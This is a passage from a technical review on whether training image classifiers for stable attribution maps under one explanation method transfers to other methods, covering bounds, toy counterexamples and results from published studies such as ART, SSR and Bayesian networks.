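| IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM | Integrated Gradients of the loss, from the image to its altered copy | An inner search that computes many gradients at every step; second derivatives |
| ART | Input gradient, compared with the image | Three search steps with gradients for two classes; second derivatives |
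| AAT and AdvAAT | Integrated Gradients from a black baseline | Seven search steps, each with a full attribution map; second derivatives |
| Estimated Hessian penalty | Input gradient | Two backward passes per random vector, plus differentiating the result to update the weights; no search |
| SSR | Input gradient | The largest eigenvalue, from the gradients of all class scores; no search |
| Weight decay and Softplus activations | None in the objective; the theory concerns the input gradient | Almost none |
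| Adversarial training with feature-map smoothing | None | That of adversarial training, plus one small block in the network |

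## Why would stability under one attribution method bring stability under another?

Most of the training objectives above use a single attribution method, but every method computes its scores from the same function $f$. If training makes $f$ smoother, other methods may also give more stable maps. Whether they do depends on what kind of smoothness each method needs to be stable, and at which inputs.

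$L$ and $H$ measure the smoothness of $f$. $L$ is the greatest length of the gradient, so the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. $H$ is the greatest size of the Hessian, so the gradient changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance. (Earlier, $H$ stood for the Hessian itself.) Both are maxima over all the inputs that a calculation passes through, and $f$ must have second derivatives there. $\|v\|$ is the ordinary length of a vector $v$, and $\|v\|_\infty$ is its largest absolute entry.

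### How smoothness limits the change in a map

An input change $\delta$ alters the plain input gradient by at most $H\|\delta\|$, the inequality behind the Hessian penalty.

Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's distance from the baseline $b$ by an average gradient, $\bar g(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla f(b + t(x-b))\,dt$. With $\odot$ for multiplication feature by feature, the map changes by

$$\mathrm{IG}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{IG}(x) = \delta \odot \bar g(x) + (x+\delta-b) \odot \big(\bar g(x+\delta) - \bar g(x)\big)$$

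The length of the first term is at most $\|\delta\|_\infty L$, because an average of gradients is no longer than the longest of them. For the second term, compare the two paths from the baseline. At step $t$ they are $t\|\delta\|$ apart, so their gradients differ by at most $Ht\|\delta\|$. The average of $t$ between 0 and 1 is 1/2, which gives

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{IG}(x)\| \le \|\delta\|_\infty L + \|x+\delta-b\|_\infty \frac{H\|\delta\|}{2}$$

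For occlusion, let $x'$ be the input with one patch masked, and split $\delta$ into a part $\delta_m$ on the patch and a part $\delta_u$ everywhere else. The mask overwrites the patch, so $\delta_m$ disappears from the masked input, which moves only from $x'$ to $x'+\delta_u$. The score $f(x) - f(x')$ therefore changes by

$$\big[f(x+\delta) - f(x+\delta_u)\big] + \Big\{\big[f(x+\delta_u) - f(x)\big] - \big[f(x'+\delta_u) - f(x')\big]\Big\}$$

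The first bracket is at most $L\|\delta_m\|$. The braces compare the effect of the same step, $\delta_u$, from two starting points. At matching points along the way the gradients differ by at most $H\|x-x'\|$, so

$$|\text{change in score}| \le L\|\delta_m\| + H\|\delta_u\|\,\|x-x'\|$$

A cruder limit also holds without second derivatives. Each of the two steps changes the output by at most $L\|\delta_u\|$, so the expression in braces can't exceed $2L\|\delta_u\|$. A small gradient is therefore enough to keep occlusion stable, whereas the plain gradient needs low curvature to be stable.

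If every value in a CIFAR-10 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by 8/255, the change has a length of about 1.74. With a black baseline, the limit for Integrated Gradients is then roughly $0.03L + 0.87H$. For occlusion of a 4-by-4 patch whose 48 colour values each change by 0.5 when masked, it is $0.22L + 6.0H$, or $3.7L$ by the cruder calculation. Low curvature helps both methods, and the curvature term dominates in the first two expressions unless $H$ is far below $L$.

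But training enforces low curvature only near the data. In the CIFAR-10 example, the inner search stays within 1.74 of a training image. An image whose values are all 0.5 is about 28 away from a black image, 16 times as far, and about 20 away from a copy of itself with half its values masked. The training objective doesn't directly limit $L$ or $H$ at those distances.

IG-NORM's penalty uses only gradients near the image, whereas AAT's penalty affects gradients along the whole line from a black image to the input, though only through their average. Neither runs the network on images with patches missing, as occlusion does. This suggests that AAT should improve stability more than IG-NORM for other methods that start from a black image, but that neither has an obvious advantage for occlusion.

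All of these limits also concern distances between maps, not ranks, so shrinking a model's output tightens them without improving top-k intersection or Kendall's tau. The top $k$ features are guaranteed to stay the same if each score changes by less than half the gap between the $k$th and next-highest scores. In the loan example, the third and fourth scores were 0.20 and 0.10, so the top three features stay the same if every score changes by less than 0.05.

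### Two models in which stability does not carry over

Take a model with one feature:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$$

The graph of $f(x) = x + \sin(100x)/100$ is nearly a straight line, with tiny ripples, but its gradient, $1 + \cos(100x)$, swings between 0 and 2. Moving $x$ from 1.005 to 1.037 takes the gradient from 2 to 0, while the occlusion score with a reference value of zero, $f(x) - f(0)$, changes by only about 0.03. By completeness, Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives the same score as occlusion here, so it is just as stable.

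In this model $L$ is 2 and $H$ is 100. The limit derived above would allow Integrated Gradients to change by 1.7, more than 50 times the actual change. High curvature removes the guarantee, but it doesn't prove a method is unstable.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced SSR, state as a theorem that the plain gradient changes at a rate of order $L$, which would mean that any model smooth enough for stable occlusion also has stable gradients. Their proof shows that two gradients of length at most $L$ differ by at most $2L$, then divides by the distance between the two inputs, which can be tiny. The family $x + a\sin(x/a)$ is a counterexample. Its gradient stays between 0 and 2 for every $a$, but its curvature reaches $1/a$, which grows without limit as $a$ shrinks, so bounding $L$ alone cannot stabilise the gradient.

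The reverse can happen when a model is smooth around the data and rough elsewhere. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \max(0,\, 1 - 2x_1)^3 \sin(100x_2)$$

and suppose that all real inputs lie near (1, 1). The second term is zero whenever $x_1$ is at least 0.5, so on real data the model simply returns $x_1$. Now let $x_1 = 1$ and move $x_2$ from 0.990 to 1.021. The output is 1 both times, and the maps, with zeros as baseline and reference, are:

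| Attribution method | Map at $x_2 = 0.990$ | Map at $x_2 = 1.021$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.94, 0.06) | (0.94, 0.06) |
| Occlusion | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley values | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Occlusion of $x_1$ and the Shapley values both use the output at $(0, x_2)$, where the ripples are at full height. Integrated Gradients also passes through the rough region, but the ripples cancel out along the path. Stability training around (1, 1) would have nothing to correct, because the curvature there is already zero.

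### Published bounds for perturbation-based methods

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, give a general limit for methods that remove features and combine the resulting outputs. It covers occlusion, Shapley values, Banzhaf values (which weight every subset of features equally) and RISE, which averages the output over random masks that keep the feature:

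$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\| \le g \cdot h \cdot \|\delta\|$$

The factor $g$ depends on how the method fills in the missing features. If it uses fixed values, or values drawn from the data without regard to the remaining features, then $g = L$. Masking two inputs in the same way cannot move them further apart, so their outputs still differ by at most $L\|\delta\|$.

The factor $h$ depends on how the method combines the outputs. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two outputs, so it can change by at most $2L\|\delta\|$. With $d$ features, the whole map can change by up to $\sqrt d$ times as much, so $h = 2\sqrt d$. Occlusion and Banzhaf values have the same factor. RISE doesn't subtract outputs, so its factor is $\sqrt d$. LIME also combines outputs linearly, but its factor depends on settings such as how it weights the masked copies, and Lin and colleagues give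 no general formula for it.

This result doesn't involve curvature, so it can hold for a ReLU network even though the network's gradient jumps from one linear piece to the next. A perturbation-based method may therefore well be fairly stable on an ordinary model, which would leave less for stability training to improve.

The theorem assumes that $L$ holds over all inputs, including unrealistic ones. Lin and colleagues consider this assumption mild, since most network architectures have some finite $L$. But a finite $L$ may still be very large, and training that smooths the model near the data does not necessarily lower it. They acknowledge that their limits are often far above the changes they measured.

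Two further assumptions apply when a method fills in missing features with values that are plausible given the remaining ones (conditional removal). The output must never exceed some size $B$, which is 1 for probabilities, and the distribution of plausible values must change slowly, at a rate of at most $M$. The factor $g$ then grows to $L + 2BM$. For data from a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Lin and colleagues derive

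$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1}) - \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9, $M$ is about 1.54. In a logistic regression with coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1, which Lin and colleagues use in their synthetic tests, $L$ is about 1.48, so $g$ would rise from 1.48 to 4.56. For a correlation of exactly 1 the formula gives infinity, although the measured changes remained finite.

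Conditional removal has the compensating advantage of giving the same map to any two models that agree on the data, as Lin and colleagues prove. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data. Models with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1) then make the same prediction for every real input. Occlusion gives them different maps, because setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output of only the first. Conditional removal would fill in the missing $x_1$ from $x_2$ and give both the same map. Conditional removal is attractive for transfer because plausible replacements keep the masked inputs closer to the region that training has smoothed, but it also brings the extra $2BM$.

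Lin and colleagues also point to weight decay as a change that should help both families of methods. Smaller weights lower the limits on both $L$ and $H$, whereas smoothing the activations with a smaller $\beta$ in Softplus lowers only the limit on $H$. Weight decay is therefore more likely than smoother activations to carry over to perturbation-based methods, and it did make LIME and Shapley maps more stable in their experiments.

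### Smoothness on most pairs of inputs

A global $L$ is hard to compute and easy to spoil, since one steep region anywhere is enough to make it large. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, replace it with a requirement on most pairs of nearby inputs. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz if, for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ drawn from the data distribution,

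$$P\big(|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\|x - x'\| \;\text{ given }\; \|x-x'\| \le r\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $r$ sets what counts as nearby and $\alpha$ is the permitted share of exceptions. They define the astuteness of an attribution method in the same form:

$$A_{r,\lambda} = P\big(\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le \lambda\|x-x'\| \;\text{ given }\; \|x-x'\| \le r\big)$$

An astuteness of 1 means that nearby inputs always get similar maps, where $\lambda$ sets how similar. The theorems show that for methods that remove one feature at a time, such as occlusion, astuteness is at least $1-\alpha$ with $\lambda = 2\sqrt d\,L$. For SHAP, with the same $\lambda$, it is at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta \ge \alpha$. The result for RISE has $\lambda = \sqrt d\,L$ but allows no exceptions, so $\alpha$ must be 0.

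The SHAP theorem requires a data distribution that includes masked inputs as well as real ones. Khan and colleagues add that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ when masked inputs are very rare. But their rarity seems to make the problem worse. If masked inputs make up 0.1% of the distribution, the model can behave erratically on all of them and hardly affect $\alpha$, yet SHAP evaluates the model on such inputs every time it explains a prediction.

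The theorem for removing one feature at a time needs the model to be smooth at the masked inputs too, just as the derivation for occlusion does. They say it needs no additional assumption, but the two-feature model above is a counterexample. If every real input has $x_1$ above 0.5, the model is perfectly smooth on the data, with $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$. The theorem would then limit the change in the occlusion map to 2.8 times the change in the input. The map actually changed by 2 when the input changed by 0.031, which is about 64 times as much.

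Astuteness is also an average over pairs of data points, whereas an attribution attack searches for the worst change near one point. Khan and colleagues estimate astuteness with $r$ set to the median distance between training points, which is large compared with an invisible change to an image. A method could therefore have high astuteness and still be easy to attack.

Making a model smoother doesn't remove jumps that come from the attribution method itself. For tabular data, LIME can sort each feature into bins before fitting its linear model. Khan and colleagues point out that two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin edge can then get completely different attribution maps, whatever the model.

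### A case of exact transfer

There is one pair of methods for which stability has to carry over. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a simplified LIME for continuous features, C-LIME. It draws copies of the input with normally distributed noise, gives them all equal weight and fits an ordinary linear regression. They prove that with enough copies, its coefficients equal the SmoothGrad map with the same noise. When the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, both are

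$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(a_i, f(a)\big)}{\sigma^2}, \qquad a \sim \mathcal N(x, \sigma^2 I)$$

In one dimension, this means that the average slope of a function over normally distributed inputs equals the slope of the best-fitting line. For $f(a) = a^2$, SmoothGrad averages $2a$ and gets $2x$. The regression slope is $2x\sigma^2/\sigma^2$, which is also $2x$.

So if training stabilises SmoothGrad, it stabilises C-LIME by exactly the same amount. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that both maps change at a limited rate, which they give as $L/(2\sigma)$. This constant appears to be too small, because for $f(x) = |x|$, where $L = 1$, the SmoothGrad score changes at a rate of about $0.8/\sigma$ near zero. A limit proportional to $L/\sigma$ still holds. Because they average over noise, SmoothGrad and C-LIME can be stable even when the model does not have low curvature. For example,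 the plain gradient of $x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ swings between 0 and 2, but SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$ averages out the ripples and gives practically 1 everywhere.

C-LIME also gives a stable map, almost exactly (1, 0), in the two-feature model where occlusion failed. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the rough region below $x_1 = 0.5$ is five standard deviations from the input, so the noisy copies almost never reach it. This suggests that how far a method moves the input matters more than whether it uses gradients.

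The equality holds only on average over the random copies, and it doesn't extend to LIME as people usually run it, with features switched fully off or sorted into bins. The number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but with the number of features times that logarithm for C-LIME. Agarwal and colleagues found that far fewer copies were enough in practice, and that SmoothGrad converged with fewer than C-LIME. With too few copies, C-LIME's map can change between two runs on the same input, and no change to the model's training would entirely prevent this.

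### Smoother decision boundaries

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) offers a geometric reason why several gradient-based methods might become more stable together. A decision boundary is the set of inputs where a model switches from one class to another. In a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is flat, and the gradient at every input is perpendicular, or normal, to it. SmoothGrad and the average gradient used in Integrated Gradients point in the same direction, so all three methods agree and are perfectly stable.

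In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of many flat segments. The gradient at an input depends on the linear piece that contains it, and the nearest boundary segment may belong to another piece. The gradient may then be normal to the extension of a segment that stops before it gets anywhere near the input. But suppose the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance around $x$. If $x'$ is the nearest boundary point and $n$ the normal there, then

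$$\|n - \nabla f(x)\| \le \lambda\|x - x'\|$$

The smoother the model, the more closely its gradient matches the nearest boundary. For a one-layer ReLU network smoothed with random noise of scale $\sigma$, the mismatch has a proven upper bound proportional to $1/\sigma$.

They tested this on 1,500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, a standard image network. The average distance between the plain gradient and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find was 8.48 for ordinary training, and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained versions. These vectors were not rescaled to length 1, since two vectors of that length can be at most 2 apart. Part of the drop may therefore come from adversarial training making the gradients smaller, without turning them towards the normal.

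There is some evidence that the maps also became clearer. With one of the adversarially trained networks, the share of scores inside a box around the labelled object rose from 0.47 to 0.60 for the plain gradient and from 0.50 to 0.65 for Integrated Gradients. But the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive scores stayed at about 0.33 for both methods. Wang and colleagues caution that some boxes miss relevant objects or include too much background.

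They also propose a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from the nearest boundary point instead of a black image. By the limit derived earlier, this should make stability easier to achieve, because the path is short and stays where training has smoothed the model. But that derivation assumes a fixed baseline. Here the baseline depends on the input, so a small change to the input could make a different boundary segment the nearest one and move the baseline far.

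The boundary account covers only methods that take gradients through the whole network, not perturbation-based methods or Grad-CAM. Attention maps are also a separate case. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that the maps' stability depends on the entropy of the attention weights (how evenly the weights are spread), not on input curvature.

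## Does training on one gradient-based method stabilise the others?

Singh and colleagues ran an early test with ART, the objective that pulls a network's input gradient towards the image. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in three ways: ordinarily, adversarially and with ART. They attacked each network's attribution maps under Integrated Gradients, the plain input gradient and GradSHAP. GradSHAP is also a gradient-based method. It draws random baselines, takes the gradient at random points between baseline and input, multiplies it by the difference between them, and averages the results to approximate Shapley values.

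The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 and tried to push the 100 highest-scored features down the ranking. The top-100 intersections, in percent, were:

| Attribution method | Ordinary | Adversarial | ART | Gap closed by adversarial training | Gap closed by ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 40.25 | 69.00 | 92.90 | 48% | 88% |
| Input gradient | 13.72 | 54.80 | 76.07 | 48% | 72% |
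| GradSHAP | 4.50 | 45.05 | 48.31 | 42% | 46% |

We calculated the last two columns ourselves by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible, which is 100 minus the ordinary network's score. For ART under Integrated Gradients, this is (92.90 − 40.25)/(100 − 40.25), or 88%.

All three methods became far more stable, so the gain transferred. But adversarial training, which uses no attribution method, closed a nearly equal share of the gap for each method. ART added about 40 percentage points to that share for Integrated Gradients and 25 for the plain gradient, but only 3 for GradSHAP, so someone using GradSHAP would have done almost as well with adversarial training. The pattern was the same for Kendall's tau (in percent), which rose from 72 with adversarial training to 92 with ART under Integrated Gradients, from 54 to 70 under the plain gradient, and only from 60 to 62 under GradSHAP.

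### What the gap-closed ratio can show

The ratio accounts for the methods' different starting points. Integrated Gradients started at 40%, so it could gain at most 60 percentage points, while GradSHAP could gain 95. This adjustment affects the ranking, because the input gradient gained the most in percentage points (62, against 53 for Integrated Gradients and 44 for GradSHAP).

However, the ratio is calculated as if every method could reach 100%. GradSHAP may not, since its random draws can give two different maps for the same unaltered image. If two such maps shared only 60% of their top 100 features, the largest possible gain would be 55.5 points, and ART would have closed 79% of the gap instead of 46%. If they shared only 50%, adversarial training would already have come close to the limit, leaving ART almost nothing to add. Singh and colleagues give no score for repeated runs on an unchanged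 image, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from poor transfer and how much from noise in GradSHAP.

Randomness can also distort the score in the other direction, because an attack on GradSHAP follows a noisy signal and may miss changes that would damage the map more. The ratio also gives every percentage point equal weight, although a rise from 5% to 45% may still leave a map too unstable to use. More than half of GradSHAP's top 100 features changed under attack even after ART.

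Singh and colleagues mainly report results for Integrated Gradients, but ART's loss contains the plain gradient. The 88% gain under Integrated Gradients is therefore the transfer result, and it is larger than the 72% gain under the plain gradient. One likely reason is that Integrated Gradients averages many gradients and multiplies the result by each pixel's distance from the baseline. With a fixed baseline, an invisible attack barely changes that distance, which makes the map more stable.

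Some of this stability may come from the image rather than the model. ART trains gradients to resemble the image, and a map that showed only each pixel's brightness would barely change under almost any attack too small to see. The high score under Integrated Gradients doesn't show how close the network's maps came to copying the image in this way.

### The gain depends on the dataset

CIFAR-10 was ART's best case. On the other three datasets, Singh and colleagues report attribution stability only for Integrated Gradients. Here are the averages for all four, in percent:

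| Dataset | Top-k: ordinary | Top-k: adversarial | Top-k: ART | Tau: ordinary | Tau: adversarial | Tau: ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.25 | 69.00 | 92.90 | 49.17 | 72.27 | 91.76 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 60.43 | 39.67 | 61.37 | 56.50 | 55.56 | 72.60 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 68.74 | 86.13 | 91.96 | 76.48 | 88.42 | 89.34 |
| Flower | 38.22 | 80.84 | 79.84 | 56.43 | 84.14 | 84.87 |

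On SVHN, ART closed only 2% of the gap in top-100 intersection. Kendall's tau rose by 16 points, so the overall ordering of the features became steadier, but the top 100 changed about as much as before. A user who looks only at the brightest part of the heatmap would notice little benefit. Adversarial training made the top 100 less stable than ordinary training did. Singh and colleagues also used a different network for SVHN, so the data may not be the only cause of this result.

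On the Flower dataset, ART and adversarial training scored about the same. The test set has only 136 images, too few for a one-point difference to mean much.

In the same table, ART scores well above IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM, the two objectives that penalise Integrated Gradients directly, but Singh and colleagues copied the scores for those two from the original publication, which used a smaller network. The network makes a large difference. For adversarial training on GTSRB, Sarkar and colleagues list a top-100 intersection of 69% on the smaller network and 86% on ART's. Compared with adversarial training on the same network, IG-SUM-NORM gained 5 points on GTSRB and 10 on Flower, while ART gained 6 on GTSRB, from a much higher start, and lost 1 on Flower.

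Combining ART with adversarial training made predictions more robust but explanations less stable than ART alone. Singh and colleagues used the inner search to find images that worsened both the prediction and the alignment between gradient and image. The resulting network classified 52% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, up from 38% with ART alone. Its top-100 intersection under Integrated Gradients fell from 93% to 74%, only 5 points above adversarial training alone.

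Later training methods raised the score under Integrated Gradients further, but they weren't tested under other attribution methods. On ART's network, Sarkar and colleagues reached 95.5% on Flower, against ART's 79.8%, but on GTSRB they led by only 0.1 points, with 92.1% against 92.0%. Their loss is built on Integrated Gradients, so these results show the gain only under the method used in training, not whether explanations from the plain gradient or GradSHAP would also become more stable.

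### Targeted attacks

Singh and colleagues also ran the attack that tries to make one image's map imitate another's. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, shuffled them to assign each a target map, and attacked Integrated Gradients. After the attack, the ART network's maps shared 70.64% of their top features with the originals, compared with 31.81% for the adversarially trained network. Kendall's tau was 64.76 for ART and 36.29 for adversarial training.

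ART's lead over adversarial training grew from 24 points under the ordinary attack to 39 under the targeted one, but both networks scored much lower. The ordinary attack is designed to reduce the top-100 intersection. If the targeted attack, which is designed for something else, reduced it further within the same limit on pixel changes, then the ordinary attack did not find the worst case, and 92.90% overstates ART's stability. But Singh and colleagues don't state the limit for the targeted attack, so larger pixel changes may explain the lower scores.

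Their opening illustration shows targeted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 under Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP and Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. They did not measure whether ART protects Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM++ builds its coarse maps from a late layer of the network, so the scores for pixel-level methods are a poor guide to how well ART would protect it.

### Finding the object is a different test

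There is some evidence on late-layer maps, but it concerns localisation, meaning whether a map highlights the object. Singh and colleagues trained networks on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and drew a box around the highlighted region in each of 5,794 images. They counted a box as correct if its intersection with the true box covered at least half of the area that the two boxes covered together. They used the plain gradient and class activation maps, which resemble Grad-CAM but weight the last layer's feature maps by the classifier's own weights. The share of correct boxes, in percent, was:

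| Network and map | Ordinary | Adversarial | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, input gradient | 50.20 | 66.73 | 82.65 |
| ResNet-50, class activation map | 60.37 | 55.24 | 58.87 |
| VGG, input gradient | 72.54 | not reported | 76.50 |
| VGG, class activation map | 48.75 | not reported | 52.88 |

With ResNet-50, the gradient maps improved by 32 points while the class activation maps got slightly worse. With VGG, an older convolutional design, both improved by about 4 points. ART's loss controls how the class score responds to individual pixels, and a network can presumably change this response in its early layers without changing which regions stand out in its last layer. ART may therefore improve the method it trains on without improving another, and whether this happens seems to depend on the network.

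Results were more even on flower photographs. Singh and colleagues turned the maps into outlines of the flower and counted an image as correct if the prediction was right and the outline matched the true one well enough. The share of correct images rose from 34% with ordinary training to 60% with ART under Integrated Gradients, and from 24% to 32% under the plain gradient. The gain was again larger under the method not used in the loss, Integrated Gradients.

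None of this measures stability, since a map that lands on the bird in the original photograph can still move elsewhere after an attack. A very stable map can also miss the bird every time, and Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian argue in *Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations* that stability training often produces such maps. They multiply the usual top-k intersection by a second one, which compares the map before the attack with a supposedly good reference map. On Flower, this lowered ART's score from 79.84 to 60.24, while adversarial training's score stayed at 80.84.

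The comparison is unfair because the reference maps came from an adversarially trained network, so adversarial training could not have lost anything. Gali and colleagues also tried using the object itself as the reference on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where they could separate it from the background by brightness. Adversarial training kept a small advantage with this more neutral reference, scoring 59% on MNIST and 43% on Fashion-MNIST, against 55% and 40% for IG-SUM-NORM. They did not repeat this check for ART.

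The choice of reference network can reverse the ranking of two methods. Sarkar and colleagues compared their maps with those of an ordinary network and got a Spearman correlation of 0.90 on Flower, versus 0.80 for IG-SUM-NORM. Gali and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as the reference and found 0.897 for the method of Sarkar and colleagues and 0.903 for IG-SUM-NORM. Nobody knows which reference network has the better maps, so neither comparison shows which method's explanations are more accurate.

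Gali and colleagues' own remedy gives a further hint of transfer. It penalises the distance between a network's plain gradient and that of an adversarially trained teacher network. Adding this penalty to ART raised the top-1,000 intersection on Flower from 80% to 87%, even though the intersection was measured with Integrated Gradients rather than the plain gradient.

### Low curvature and stable rankings

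Curvature penalties seem more likely than ART to transfer, because they smooth the function itself without requiring its gradient to resemble anything. Wang and colleagues proposed SSR, which penalises the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, to make all gradient-based methods more robust. They also found SmoothGrad more robust than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on the same models. A variant with uniformly distributed noise was even more robust by some similarity measures, but neither version was best overall.

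These differences make it harder to claim that training on one method stabilises "all" the others. A method that is already steady on an ordinary network has less to gain from retraining. A user may also get much of the benefit by averaging over noisy copies, which works on an existing model and does not reduce its accuracy. Isolating SSR's contribution requires comparing each method on networks trained with and without the penalty, as Singh and colleagues did for ART.

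Dombrowski and colleagues found that combining weight decay, Softplus and a Hessian penalty improved plain gradient maps. Their theory applies most directly to the plain gradient, so this result supports the theory more than it supports transfer.

The limit derived earlier for Integrated Gradients suggests that lower curvature should help there too. But that limit doesn't protect rankings, as a linear model shows. Let

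$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$$

This function has no curvature. Its gradient is (2, 1) everywhere, so a plain gradient map always ranks $x_1$ first. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives $(2x_1, x_2)$. At the input (0.51, 1), the map is (1.02, 1) and $x_1$ comes first. At (0.49, 1), it is (0.98, 1) and $x_2$ comes first. The top-1 intersection between these two inputs is 100% under the plain gradient and 0% under Integrated Gradients, although $x_1$'s score changed by only 0.04. A curvature penalty could not fix this, because the curvature is already zero.

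The same example applies to R2ET, the training method that aims to keep features in the same order. According to *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, R2ET directly widens the gaps between feature scores and disregards curvature. In the example, the two gradient scores are already far apart, but the Integrated Gradients scores are nearly tied. Wide gaps under one attribution method don't guarantee wide gaps under another, so a gain in rank stability could be more specific to the chosen method than a gain from smoothing. It would be easy to test this by training R2ET with one method's scores and attacking another's.

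### Averaging over many networks

*Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021) tested a training method with no attribution term. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. Its prediction is the average output of many sets of weights drawn from that distribution, and its explanation is the average of their attribution maps. Carbone and colleagues used up to 100 sets and computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation.

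Their theoretical argument splits the gradient into a part that points along the data and a part $\nabla_x^\perp f$ that points away from it. Suppose a corner pixel is black in every training image. The data then say nothing about how the network should respond to that pixel, so an ordinary network may end up with a large and arbitrary response. Across many sampled networks these arbitrary responses differ in sign and tend to cancel:

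$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\nabla_x^{\perp} f(x, w)\big] = 0$$

The proof requires an infinitely wide network, unlimited training data and a prior that favours no particular weights. Carbone and colleagues argue that the result extends to any gradient-based attribution method, though their experiments cover only relevance propagation.

They attacked 500 test images from each dataset and measured how many of the most relevant pixels stayed the same. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the Bayesian maps were more stable than those of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. This held under three propagation rules, which treat positive and negative contributions differently, and for attacks aimed directly at the maps. On CIFAR-10, with a residual network, the improvement was modest, probably because the dataset is too complex for its size to meet the theorem's conditions. They did not try ImageNet because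 Bayesian training would have taken too much computation.

The consistency across the three rules is encouraging, but they are variants of one method. The design also doesn't separate the effect of training from that of averaging, since each Bayesian map is an average over many networks and averaging steadies a map by itself, much as it does in SmoothGrad. One could isolate the training's contribution by comparing a single sampled network with an ordinary one, or by averaging the maps of several ordinary networks. The attacks may also have been weaker against the Bayesian models. They follow the average gradient, much of which cancels according to the theorem, so they have less information to guide them.

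Carbone and colleagues found that in ordinary networks, the maps changed greatly even for images whose class probabilities hardly changed. In Bayesian networks, images with steadier probabilities also had steadier maps, and this relationship grew stronger with more samples.

### Distortion also spreads between methods

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) ran the reverse experiment in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. They fine-tuned networks to distort the maps of one attribution method while keeping their accuracy, and found that the distortion carried over to other methods. This supports the idea that the methods depend on shared properties of the network, which training can change for all of them at once. It is weaker evidence that stability will spread in the same way, because a distorted map only has to be wrong at the original image, while a stable map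 has to stay similar under every small change to that image.

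## Does the gain reach perturbation-based methods?

LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion can give different maps for two nearby inputs because the model responds differently to their masked copies. Training can affect those responses. LIME and KernelSHAP also choose their masks at random, so their maps can differ even for the same model and input. Occlusion has no random step, so it doesn't have this problem.

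### Random masks give random scores

Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 + 0.25\,x_1$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). If $x_1$ changes from 0 to 1 first, it adds 0.25 to the output and $x_2$ then adds 1. If $x_2$ changes first, it adds nothing and $x_1$ then adds 1.25. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ ranks first.

For an image, a program has to sample the orders. Suppose that it draws four at random here:

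| Orders in which $x_1$ joins second | Probability | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 1/16 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 of 4 | 4/16 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 of 4 | 6/16 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 of 4 | 4/16 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 4 | 1/16 | 1.25 | 0.00 |

The first two rows rank the wrong feature first, which happens 31% of the time. Two runs on the same unaltered input rank different features first 43% of the time, but with 100 orders this falls to about 1%. KernelSHAP and LIME sample masked inputs instead of orders, but they have the same kind of error.

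This error also affects any measurement of stability. Let $\hat\phi$ be a sampled score, $\phi$ the exact one and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the sampling error. If the two runs use independent samples, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\phi(x+\delta) - \hat\phi(x))^2\big] = (\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x))^2 + 2\sigma^2$$

Even if training reduced the first term to zero, the second would remain. In the example, $\sigma$ is 0.25 with four orders, so the score of $x_1$ typically differs by about 0.35 between runs. With 100 orders, the difference falls to about 0.07.

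Training can still change $\sigma$. In a model such as $2x_1 + x_2$, each feature adds the same amount in every order, so a single order gives the exact scores. A model whose features interact less therefore has less sampling noise, but drawing more samples reduces the noise more directly.

### LIME's settings and adversarial training

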